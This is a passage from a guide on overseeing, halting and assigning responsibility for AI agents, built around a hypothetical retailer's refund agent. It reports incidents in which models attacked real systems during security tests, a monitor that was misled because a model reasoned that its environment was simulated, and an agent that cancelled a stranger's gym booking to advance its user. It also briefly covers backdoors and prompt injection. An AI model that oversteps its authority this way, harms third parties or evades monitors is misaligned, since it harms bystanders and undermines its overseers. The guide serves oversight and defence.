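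The review covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

That review missed a batch of runs. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts (the records of each run), partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic discovered more runs with internet access. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The review missed this incident because the search hadn't found the relevant transcripts, so nobody had judged whether the model's actions were harmful.

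Anthropic then ran a much wider search in two stages. The first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%). In the second, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken a person more than 17 years without a break at one minute each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

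This is good evidence that such incidents were rare, but finding four known cases is a weak test of the search. A method that detects only half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The first stage could also miss harm done entirely inside a company's own network, where a public address might never appear. Hiding invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds would be a stronger test.

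The retailer can avoid the earlier mistake by comparing the number of tasks it searched with the number it handled. If it handled 900,000 tasks in 90 days and the search covered 880,000, somebody should find the other 20,000 before reporting that the rest were clean. The total should come from a source other than the search, such as the server that issues task tokens.

### What Anthropic's monitors would have caught

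Anthropic also tested its monitors on the first three incidents:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for cyberattacks | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto mode, share of actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Review after the fact | Would probably have missed it | Would have flagged it | Would have flagged it |

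The classifiers did best, but they flag almost any offensive security work, including the tests' own instructions, so Anthropic leaves them out of these tests. Its new blocking monitors also caught the behaviour reliably. This is encouraging, although Anthropic built them after the incidents and with this kind of failure in mind.

Auto mode, the reviewer in Anthropic's coding tool, blocked few of the research model's actions, possibly because the run looked like an ordinary security exercise, which its instructions allowed. Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, so a denied action should count towards stopping the run.

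The after-the-fact review failed in a more worrying way. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning but left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Removing the reasoning everywhere would cause the monitor to miss other harmful actions. It caught the research model only because that model's reasoning identified the harm. It makes sense to run such a monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and to raise an alarm if either check finds a problem. This requires more computing and produces more false alarms.

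Anthropic's investigators had also relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models apparently thought they were attacking a simulation. By September it had concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards that belief. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real at only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's statements. An investigator under pressure to report quickly can still publish what the model did and when, and leave the explanation open.

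### How long discovery takes

| Case in 2026 | Action | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | About 12 to 16 weeks |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About six to eight months |
| OpenAI's training escape | 20 September | An alert the same day | Up to 15 minutes |

Anthropic's search took a day once it began, so the speed of the search contributed little to the delays. The company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 10% sample would have had a 90% chance of missing any particular run. By contrast, when the model in the Mythos 5 incident published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public repository, PyPI's automatic checks removed it in under an hour, though fifteen systems had already installed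 it.

Less severe actions can be harder to find because they cause no obvious damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts them into four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the actions involved US government websites. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and notified each agency.

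The second group fits the false tip to Philadelphia police, which Anthropic took two months to report. Delays can also occur before discovery. In the July review, Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after finding the incidents, but the earliest was already about three months old. Faster reporting would have let those organisations know at most three days sooner, while continuous monitoring could have let them know months sooner. The retailer should therefore record when a harmful action happened, when staff discovered it and when they told the people affected.

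### Rehearsing the response

The retailer's staff can start by working through the case of copy 7 together on paper. This will reveal missing phone numbers and disagreements about who may switch off refunds, but not whether the switch works. To test the switch, the retailer needs a drill with test customers, test payment cards and a harmless event that should set off an alert. The person running the drill records when the event happens and doesn't warn the staff on duty.

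These are the times to measure:

| From | To | What a long delay suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Test action | Alert | The monitor runs too rarely or the logs arrive late |
| Alert | A person acknowledges it | Too many false alarms, or nobody on duty |
| Acknowledgement | Order to stop | Staff lack evidence or permission |
| Order to stop | Last model output | The halt system is slow |
| Order to stop | Last request a service accepts | Revocation is slow |
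| Order to stop | Last effect outside | Queued work has no cancel button |
| Alert | Complete list of affected customers | The logs don't share identifiers |
| Alert | Message to those customers | Nobody has prepared one |
| Order to stop | Safe return to service | The repair or its test takes too long |

The return to service should count only when the failed control has passed a new test, or staff may learn to hurry the repair.

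The retailer should run some drills at night and at weekends. In others, it should disable the automatic shutdown so that staff have to stop the agent by hand, as OpenAI's staff did in September. It should also turn off the halt service itself during a drill and check that refunds stop. One good result proves little, so the retailer should plan around the slowest recent drill rather than the average.

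Operators can then use the measured times to set the agent's limits. Suppose the slowest drill takes 40 minutes from the test action to the last request a service accepts. At ten records a second, a stolen credential with access to every order could expose 24,000 records in that time. Halving the response time would still leave 12,000 exposed. A limit of six records a minute would reduce the figure to 240 without a faster response, but the agent handles about seven messages a minute, so the limit would also delay honest customers. Restricting each credential to one customer's orders limits the exposure without that delay.

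## Assigning responsibility for what an agent does

Someone may lose money or privacy before staff can stop a faulty agent. Suppose the harness reuses a stored answer and shows Maria's address to another customer. The retailer must then determine which component caused the disclosure, who had a duty to prevent it, and who must pay for the harm. It can use the log to trace the answer to the cache. Whether the retailer or the provider should have tested the cache depends on what they agreed, and what Maria can claim depends on the law.

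The other two questions can remain unanswered even when the cause is known. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, the Australian system that manages health data for more than 27 million people. The agent's role was public by 1 October, when VicNews published *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026), but responsibility for the attack was still unsettled. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that experts wanted the company charged.

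### When the log doesn't point to a culprit

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why investigators may fail to find the cause of harm when several agents share a task. The records may be incomplete, or they may be complete but not show which step was decisive. There may also be no decisive step, because the harm came from several actions that were each reasonable.

For example, the photo agent's designers might tell it to answer "damaged" when in doubt, to spare honest customers an argument. The refund agent's designers assume that "damaged" means the photo clearly shows damage. A manager sets the limit for automatic refunds at €100, believing that staff check doubtful photos. The retailer then refunds hundreds of undamaged kettles, although nobody made an obviously bad decision. Better logs would help with the first two problems but not with this one. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest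 assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding a single culprit afterwards.

Investigators may also identify the agent but fail to connect it to a person. This happens when agents share an account, when an agent serves many people without recording which one each task was for, or when nobody has linked the agent to an owner. The refund agent avoids the first two problems because it has its own identity and its tokens include the customer number. To avoid the third, the retailer has to appoint an owner.

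### Four arrangements inside the company

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies, but they don't provide a model policy. The retailer could start with four arrangements.

**Each agent should have a named owner.** The refund agent already has one, the head of customer service. Reid and colleagues want one identifiable party to answer for an agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on it. The owner should be a person, because members of a committee can each assume that another is watching. The retailer also needs a rule for when the owner leaves. The simplest is for the authorisation server to stop issuing tokens to any agent without a current owner, so that the agent loses its access.

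Someone other than the agent's owner, such as the head of security, should approve any expansion of the agent's access, because the owner benefits when the agent does more. This includes new tools, new data, higher caps and the removal of a human check. The approval should record the largest additional loss the change makes possible and the date the approval expires unless someone renews it.

The operator on duty must be able to stop the agent without asking the owner first. When OpenAI's monitoring detected network scanning in June 2026, staff could have stopped the test but advised against it. A written rule can make stopping easier, for example by allowing any operator to halt refunds for two hours on suspicion alone, with no penalty for being wrong. A mistaken two-hour halt delays about 830 customers, and the owner can accept that delay in advance.

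The retailer needs a **written split of duties with the provider** even if it runs the agent itself, because another company usually supplies the model.

### The split between retailer and provider

OpenAI distinguishes agents that a company runs on its own infrastructure from agents that run on a provider's platform. A provider that runs the agent takes on much of the responsibility for securing the service and isolating its customers from one another. The company using the agent still decides who may use it, which data and applications it can reach, how much authority it has and when a person must approve an action. If the platform stores credentials, the provider has to protect them, but the company has to restrict and check the access they give.

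For the refund agent, the split could look like this:

| Duty | If the retailer runs the agent | If a provider runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the model service | Model provider | Provider |
| Patch the harness and keep customers' sessions apart | Retailer's engineers | Provider |
| Protect stored credentials | Retailer's engineers | Provider, for those it stores |
| Decide which data and tools the agent may use | Head of customer service proposes, head of security approves | The same two people |
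| Enforce the €100 limit and the daily cap | Retailer's payments team | Retailer's payments team |
| Decide on refunds above the limits | Support staff | Support staff |
| Keep logs | Retailer's engineers | Provider for the harness, retailer for payments |
| Halt the agent | Operator freezes the machine | Operator switches off refunds and revokes access, provider ends the run |
| Tell affected customers | Head of customer service | Head of customer service, with facts the provider must supply within 24 hours |
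| Compensate customers | Retailer | Retailer, which may then claim from the provider |

The payments team is responsible for refund limits in both columns because the retailer owns the payment service. The disclosure of Maria's address was a failure to keep sessions apart, so the provider is responsible for it in the right-hand column. The retailer should still have tried the service with two test customers before launch.

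Responsibility is most confusing when the provider and the retailer each run part of the system. A provider's agent may reach the order database through a connector, a small program that runs on the retailer's own servers. OpenAI points out that such a connector doesn't become the provider's responsibility just because the provider's agent starts the request. If nobody at the retailer knows this, the connector will go unpatched.

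OpenAI also holds that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. This rule makes sense for customers, who shouldn't have to work out which company's software failed. When OpenAI and the retailer settle responsibility between themselves, the rule is convenient for OpenAI, and the retailer doesn't have to accept it. If a provider fails to keep sessions apart, it has caused a loss that the retailer could hardly have prevented.

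The contract determines how much of that loss the retailer can recover. Suppose the retailer pays €2,000 a month, and the contract limits the provider's liability to a year's fees, or €24,000. If a fault in the provider's harness uses up the €5,000 daily refund allowance every day for two weeks, the retailer loses €70,000 and can recover at most €24,000. The retailer bears the remaining €46,000 even if everyone agrees the provider was at fault. The retailer can negotiate a higher limit on liability, but lowering the daily allowance may be cheaper.

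### What the law has settled

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided on 14 February 2024. Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot suggested that he could apply for its reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later told him that Air Canada didn't allow this, and he brought a small claim.

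Air Canada's defence was that the chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and had to answer for itself. The tribunal did not accept this, as McMillan's *A Word of Caution* reports. According to Thompson's *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024), the tribunal found that the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages.

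The decision supports a customer who relies on a false statement by the refund agent, such as a promise of €140. But Hedley (2024), in a message to a law mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The case also concerned words rather than actions, and the dispute was between a customer and a deployer, so the decision gives little help to a retailer that wants its money back from a provider.

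A California statute now bars the kind of argument Air Canada made. The governor approved *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and the resulting section of the Civil Code, *California § 1714.46* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

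The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party shares the fault. The person harmed must still establish a claim, for example under the state's older rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, which a California Legislature (2025) analysis of the bill describes. So the statute removes one defense but doesn't decide who pays. If a customer sued both the retailer and its provider, the two companies could blame each other but not the agent.

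The European Union's AI Act assigns duties rather than compensation. A provider of a high-risk system, such as the credit agent that decides who may pay in instalments, must manage its risks, document it, supply instructions and design it so people can oversee it. A deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and report serious incidents. A company that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties. These rules apply to credit systems from December 2027. The Act's transparency rules also cover the refund agent, so customers must know they are dealing with an AI.

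According to Orrick, the July 2026 amendment also gave the EU's AI Office exclusive authority to supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. The AI Office may therefore supervise an agent that a retailer buys complete from a model developer. If the retailer builds its own agent on another company's model, a national authority will usually supervise it.

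Compensation comes from other laws, such as the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but doesn't have to prove negligence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. A company without usable logs could have trouble defending itself.

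The directive will rarely apply to the refund agent, though. It covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. It doesn't cover a breach of privacy alone or purely financial losses, such as a refund that never arrives.

Maria would instead rely on the General Data Protection Regulation to claim for the disclosure of her address. She could claim from the retailer, which decides how to use her data. She could also claim from a provider that handles the data for the retailer, if the provider broke its own duties under the regulation or ignored the retailer's lawful instructions. If both are responsible, either may have to pay her in full and could then recover the other's share. This answers the third question for Maria, because she doesn't have to find out who was supposed to test the cache.

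According to Mondaq's *Who is responsible for AI mistakes*, Australian law has not definitively settled whether the user or the developer is responsible when an AI makes a mistake, and courts will probably decide case by case.

### The gym booking in Melbourne

Andrew Bird, who works in the AI industry in Melbourne, was tired of competing for places in a popular pilates class. According to *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* (Tidy, 2026), in April 2026 he gave the task of getting a place to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. ABC News in Australia made the case public in August.

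The agent found a way around the gym's booking rules and reserved classes months in advance. Bird then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for a class. The booking software didn't check whether a customer was allowed to cancel someone else's place. The agent tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list, which moved Bird from fourth to third.

Bird asked the agent to put the stranger it had removed back on the list. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* quotes its reply: "Bad news – I can't add them back". The software allowed the agent to remove the person but not to restore them. Bird then had the agent write a security report and send a warning about the flaw.

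The story depends heavily on Bird, who sells AI products and has since deleted his blog post about it. Some readers doubted it for that reason. But the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) took the report seriously enough to issue advice the next day. It described the incident as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intent.

At least five parties could have prevented the cancellation:

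| Party | Possible prevention | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the booking software | Let customers cancel only their own places | Somebody has to apply the check to every function |
| Gym | Ask the supplier how it tests such checks | A gym may not be able to judge the answer |
| Bird | Require his approval before the agent changes anything on another company's system | He has to notice that a change affects someone else |
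| OpenClaw's developers | Make that approval the default | Users can turn it off |
| Model provider | Train the model not to exploit such flaws | It will sometimes fail |

Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Information Age that any harness could have done this and that the latest leading models would usually refuse. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio said that the user's goal, the agent's autonomy and the broken authorisation all contributed, and that there should have been safeguards against all three.

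The software maker had the most reliable remedy, a single check that would have stopped Bird's agent, every other agent and any person who found the same flaw. This doesn't excuse Bird, who had asked to move up a queue, which can happen only if someone ahead leaves or loses their place. He didn't intend for anyone to lose their place, but he had given the agent no reason to rule that out. The Signals Directorate advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review what they do. Limiting the agent to low-risk tasks probably wouldn't have helped, because booking a gym class looks very low-risk. Review would have helped if the agent had needed approval before its test.

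In California, Bird couldn't defend himself by saying that the agent had acted on its own, but he could argue that the software maker was partly at fault. The person who lost a place in the queue would still have to show a loss large enough to justify a lawsuit.

The retailer should see itself in the gym's position as well as in Bird's. Customers' agents will try whatever its website allows, so it is better for the retailer to find a missing check before an agent does.

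### Agents that cross company boundaries

Reid and colleagues sort systems of several agents into three tiers, according to the minimum set of rules that all the agents' operators share.

| Tier | Example | Who can impose controls |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation runs every agent | Refund agent and photo agent | The retailer, on everything |
| Federated governance: several organisations accept common rules | Refund agent and the courier's agent | Each company on its own agents, the agreement on what passes between them |
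| Open environment: no common rules | Refund agent and a stranger's shopping agent | The retailer, on its own side only |

A system can change tier without the retailer doing anything. For example, a support agent designed for human customers moves into the third tier as soon as a customer uses an agent to contact it.

In the second tier, the usual problem is that neither company can see the other's records. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. While the agent negotiates with a supplier's agent over several days, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The purchasing agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

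The cause, an outdated check, is easy to find. The buyer was responsible for avoiding it, since its system should have checked again before the agent committed to the deal. Deciding who pays is harder, because the supplier may already have shipped the servers in good faith, and the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues also suggest that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period in which either company could cancel before the goods leave the warehouse.

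The framework proposes that companies working together regularly also agree on identities that each side can verify, a shared log that reveals tampering, and records that each company signs for its own agents. A signature commits the company to its version of events, though it doesn't prove that an action took place.

The agreement should also define ordinary words such as "delivered". If the courier records a parcel as delivered when it reaches a collection point, but the retailer takes the word to mean that the customer has it, the refund agent will count its 30 days from the wrong date. Both logs will be accurate, and each company will believe the other made the mistake. The agreement should state which definition applies, whom to call to stop each agent, and who pays if the records conflict.

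None of this works in an open environment, where no organisation can require every agent to have a verifiable identity. An agent that cheats can return under another name. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who studied Moltbook, a social network for agents, and could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person.

The retailer therefore can't count on finding anyone to hold responsible for what a stranger's agent does. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every unknown agent as a possible attacker. They also advise companies that choose tight control to restrict what their own agents can do. The retailer will probably bear any loss that still occurs, so its account limits matter more here than its contracts.

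### Does the approver just take the blame?

Refunds above €100 go to support staff such as Jonas. If he approves a fraudulent refund of €140, the log will contain his name, and a manager could easily decide the mistake was his. The objection to this arrangement is that it gives the company someone to blame without giving them real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

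Good evidence supports the objection. Few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused the dangerous command, so when a company blames one approver for such a mistake, it blames them for what most people in the same position would do. Fatigue is only part of the problem. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers start to trust the system's output and over time can lose the skill to judge the work at all.

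Somebody has to answer for the agent, because a company can't punish it or make it fear dismissal, but it doesn't follow that this should be Jonas. The owner, who decided how many refunds he has to check, and the designers, who decided what appears on his screen, had more control over the outcome than he did.

A second reply is that approvers who risk no blame have little reason to look carefully. This is partly right for approvers with enough time and information. But Jonas doesn't have enough time, and the threat of blame won't change that. It may even lead him to refuse honest customers, because he is less likely to get into trouble for wrongly refusing a refund than for approving a fraudulent one.

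So the objection is a strong argument against making the approver solely responsible, but not against having approvers. Jonas should answer for a decision only to the extent that he could have made a better one, so the retailer has to provide him with several things.

A reviewer needs a manageable workload. At two minutes each, one person can check 30 refunds an hour. If 45 arrive every hour, 60 will be waiting after four hours, which is another two hours of work. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers, instead of expecting people to work faster. They also suggest tracking how long reviewers spend on each request and how often they overrule the agent.

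Jonas also needs the power to act on what he sees. If ten suspicious refunds arrive in a row, he should be able to pause the agent and reverse any actions that haven't yet taken effect, not just refuse the refunds one at a time. He should also decide some ordinary cases without the agent's recommendation, so that he keeps the ability to judge them.

Finally, the retailer has to find out whether its approvers can do the job. Reid and colleagues propose inserting cases with a known correct answer and comparing what approvers catch under normal conditions with what they catch given plenty of time. Suppose the retailer's approvers catch 36 of 40 inserted false claims without time pressure, but only 18 of a similar 40 on a normal day. Working conditions then account for the 18 extra misses, which are the owner's responsibility. If Jonas does much worse than colleagues with the same workload, the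 problem may be his training or a lack of care.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Providers must design the systems so that those people can override or stop them. The refund agent probably falls outside these rules, but they are a reasonable minimum for anyone named in an approval log.

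With those conditions in place, it is fair to hold Jonas responsible for some mistakes. If he approves a refund for a cracked kettle on a quiet morning, even though the photo on his screen shows a toaster, he should be held accountable. If an attacker had altered the delivery record he relied on, or the request was the sixtieth in his queue, the retailer should look first at the people who run the system.

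## Checking whether a model, agent or provider can be trusted

The people who run the system also depend on parts they didn't build and can't inspect. Suppose the retailer moves its refund agent to a provider's platform. The provider says that a particular model answers the customers and that nobody at the provider can read their messages, but the retailer sees only the replies. Trust here means relying on a stated claim because there is evidence for it, so a statement like "We trust our provider" needs to specify the claim and the evidence.

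The retailer may need evidence for five claims:

- **Model:** the replies come from the model the retailer is paying for.
- **Code:** the harness is the version that somebody reviewed.
- **Operator:** the company named in the contract runs the service.
- **Data:** nobody outside the agreed system can read customers' messages.
- **Behaviour:** the agent rarely follows instructions hidden in a message.

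Evidence for one claim may not support the others. For example, a reputable company can serve the wrong model by mistake, and an administrator can copy every message from a server running the right model.

Other agents need this evidence too. When the refund agent queries the courier's agent, it has perhaps a second to decide whether to accept the answer. Software can verify a signature in that time but can't judge an audit report, so people at the retailer should assess the courier beforehand. They can then give the software a list of accepted operators and software versions to check against the credentials the courier's agent presents.

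### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation lets the retailer check which software is running on a machine that someone else controls. The retailer encrypts its customers' messages and releases the key only to a machine that passes the check.

1. **Protected hardware.** The provider runs the harness in a confidential virtual machine, like those in Airlock. The processor holds a signing key that its manufacturer has certified.
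2. **Measurement.** The hardware hashes the first piece of software, and each piece then hashes the next before starting it.
3. **Signed report.** The retailer sends a new random number. The processor signs a report containing that number, the measurement and a public key created inside the virtual machine.
4. **Comparison.** The retailer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
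5. **Release of keys.** If everything matches, the retailer encrypts the message key with the machine's public key and sends it. Otherwise the machine gets nothing it can read.

A change to any piece in step 2 changes the final value, as in the hash chain of a tamper-evident log. The random number in step 3 prevents the provider from reusing an old report from when the right software was running. The public key ties the report to one machine, so nobody can show the retailer a report from a clean machine and then pass the data to another.

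Step 4 is the hardest in practice. If the provider supplies only the expected hash, the retailer learns only that the same unknown program runs every day. To establish what the program does, somebody has to review the source code and compile it by a process that always produces an identical file. Every security patch changes the hash, so the retailer has to add the new value to its list and remove the old one, or it will keep accepting a version with a known flaw.

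Attestation shows that the expected software started, not that it behaves well. The measurement will still match if the harness has a bug that mixes up customers' sessions or if a prompt injection succeeds.

The hardware can also fail. In the TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, researchers attached equipment to an Intel server's memory and extracted a key that let them forge attestation reports. The attack requires physical access, which the cloud company's staff have. Attestation therefore protects the retailer better against a hacker who has broken into the cloud company's software than against a dishonest employee in the data centre.

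### Omega, a system for trusted agents in the cloud

An agent's behaviour depends on the program in its virtual machine, but also on a model running on a graphics processor (GPU) and on prompts and tools from several companies. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that extends attestation to these other parts.

Omega puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine rather than giving each agent its own. Each machine took about 18 seconds to start in Omega's measurements, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 per server. The shared machine has three levels of privilege. A small monitor has the most. Below it, an orchestrator checks every tool call and every message between agents against a policy. The agents have the least privilege and no direct network access. The model runs on a GPU that encrypts its traffic and can attest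 to its own state. Airlock differs from Omega in putting the supervisor in a separate virtual machine.

A user verifies the platform once, because checking everything for every request would be slow. After that, each result comes with a short report containing hashes of the model, the agent's code, the policy, the input and the output. For Maria's refund, the retailer could confirm that version 3.2 of the agent produced this request from these inputs under this policy. Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to show that a valid report implies that a genuine Omega machine computed the result, assuming the hardware's own attestation works.

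| Measurement | Omega's result |
|---|---|
| Starting an agent | About 0.1 seconds, against 6.5 for an ordinary virtual machine |
| Time per turn, compared with containers | 36% longer on average |
| Time per turn, compared with ordinary virtual machines | 7% longer on average |
| Time per turn, compared with one confidential machine per agent | 5 to 20% shorter |
| Attesting the platform, the model and the agent | 8.3, 15.6 and 1.6 seconds |
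| Attesting one input and output | About 0.2 seconds |
| Checking a tool call against the policy | About 0.04 seconds |

The times per turn exclude attestation. A first request that needs all three checks would take another 25.5 seconds, but Omega can reuse the attestation reports, so later requests need only the 0.2 seconds. This is a small delay for a refund agent that handles seven messages a minute.

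The prototype ran these tests without isolation between privilege levels or measured start-up. Bodea and colleagues estimated from a separate measurement that the isolation would add at most 0.03% to the time. The speed figures are plausible, so far as that estimate goes, but the tests give no evidence that the isolation would stop a compromised agent from reaching its neighbours.

They also tested the policies on five kinds of attack. Between 90% and 100% of attempts succeeded without a policy, and none succeeded with one. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the policies, which makes this result less impressive. For one of the five kinds, the result also depends on the user refusing a request for confirmation, and few testers in Anthropic's approval experiment refused.

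Bodea and colleagues list attestation as Omega's defence against a model with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret trigger activates. Attestation stops someone from substituting a backdoored copy, but it doesn't detect a backdoor that was already in the model when its developer released it, because the model's hash still matches the expected one. They explicitly assume that a component Omega has verified behaves as it should.

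### Signed components and bills of materials

Many of the retailer's components never run on attested hardware, but their publishers can sign them. A publisher hashes a package and signs the hash with a private key, and the harness verifies the signature before installing the package. This establishes who released the package and that nobody has changed it since. If an attacker gets into the publisher's build system, though, any malicious package built and signed there will have a valid signature.

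If a tool description is signed, the harness can reject a copy that was altered in transit. A publisher can still sign a harmful change to its own description, so the gateway also needs to check descriptions against its hashes of the approved versions. For a tool on a supplier's server, only attestation of that server could show which program answers the calls.

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, with their versions, suppliers and usually hashes. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have fields for AI models and datasets. An agent's list should go beyond ordinary software packages:

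| Component | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model | `support-model-2026-10-18`, with the supplier's name |
| Instructions | `refund-instructions-41` |
| Harness | `support/refund-agent`, version 3.2, with every package it includes |
| Policy | `refund-rules-12` |
| Tools | Order database, payment service and email sender, with a hash of each description |
| Other agents | Photo agent, and the courier's agent with its operator |

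When somebody reports a flaw in an image-decoding package, the retailer can search these lists and find every affected agent within minutes.

The list describes the agent as its developers built it, so it soon becomes out of date if the agent installs packages while it works. The entries are also only claims. A supplier may name its model without giving a hash of the weights (the numbers that training produces), and it rarely lists the training data in full. The list is stronger evidence if the retailer can compare the hashes in it with those in an attestation report.

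### Which model produced the answer

A user can't reliably tell which model produced an answer, even a good one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a routing service could secretly switch to a cheaper model, or an attacker could tamper with the text on its way to the user.

A provider can prove cryptographically, without special hardware, which model produced a reply. It first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each reply it sends a proof that the committed model produced that reply, which the client can check without seeing the weights. Until recently, this was too slow to be practical. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) put the best earlier method at thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

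In November, Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve, a much faster prototype. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Proving a reply took about 72 times as much computing per GPU as producing it, and 94 times under the heaviest load. A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, and a single processor thread checks it in about 21 seconds.

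If each of the retailer's 10,000 daily messages needed one such proof, the daily totals would be

10,000 × 18.78 MB ≈ 188 GB

10,000 × 21 s = 210,000 s ≈ 58 hours

of storage and single-thread checking. If the model costs €100 a day to run, the proofs would cost about €7,200. The retailer could instead ask for proofs of 100 randomly chosen replies, after it has received them, for about €72. A provider that uses a cheaper model for 5% of replies would then get caught with probability

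1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The figure falls to about 10% for an attacker who alters only ten replies a day. Sampling works well as a check on a provider that cuts costs, but poorly against targeted tampering.

FlashProve's team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the published paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

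Methods that require less computation give weaker guarantees or need more cooperation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it writes. Another provider can later use them to detect a changed model or prompt with a fraction of the original computation. The checker needs its own copy of the model, so the method suits open models, or auditors with access to a closed one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) explores a compromise between these methods and more demanding ones, using lighter proofs.

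For everyday refunds, attested hardware is more practical because it adds only a few per cent to the running time, while a full proof multiplies the computing by 72. The proof is more useful to someone who doesn't want to rely on the processor's manufacturer or the data centre's staff. It could also show that the running model is the one that outsiders evaluated. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) points out that an auditor needs to know this because a modified version may invalidate the evaluation results. An evaluator could publish the commitment of the model it tested, and customers could then check every later proof against it.

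### What certificates examine

Buyers usually rely on auditors to check whether the provider trains its staff, removes former employees' accounts and deletes data on time, because neither attestation nor a proof can show these things.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | How an organisation manages AI: policies, roles, risk and impact assessments | A service's controls for security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Safeguards for AI agents, including tests of how the agent responds to attacks |
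| How often | A three-year certificate with yearly surveillance audits | Type 1 covers one date; Type 2 covers a period, often six or twelve months | A one-year certificate with technical tests at least every quarter |
| What it leaves out | Whether a particular model gives safe answers | Most behaviour specific to AI, and any service outside the chosen scope | The buyer's own tools, data and limits |

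ISO/IEC 42001 is an international management standard. A company can meet it with a careful process for deciding which risks to accept, and still accept risks that the retailer wouldn't. SOC 2 is an accountant's report, not a certificate. The full report is more useful than the logo on a provider's website because it lists the exceptions the auditor found and the controls the customer has to operate. If those controls include removing former employees' access, a retailer that doesn't do this doesn't get the protection the report describes.

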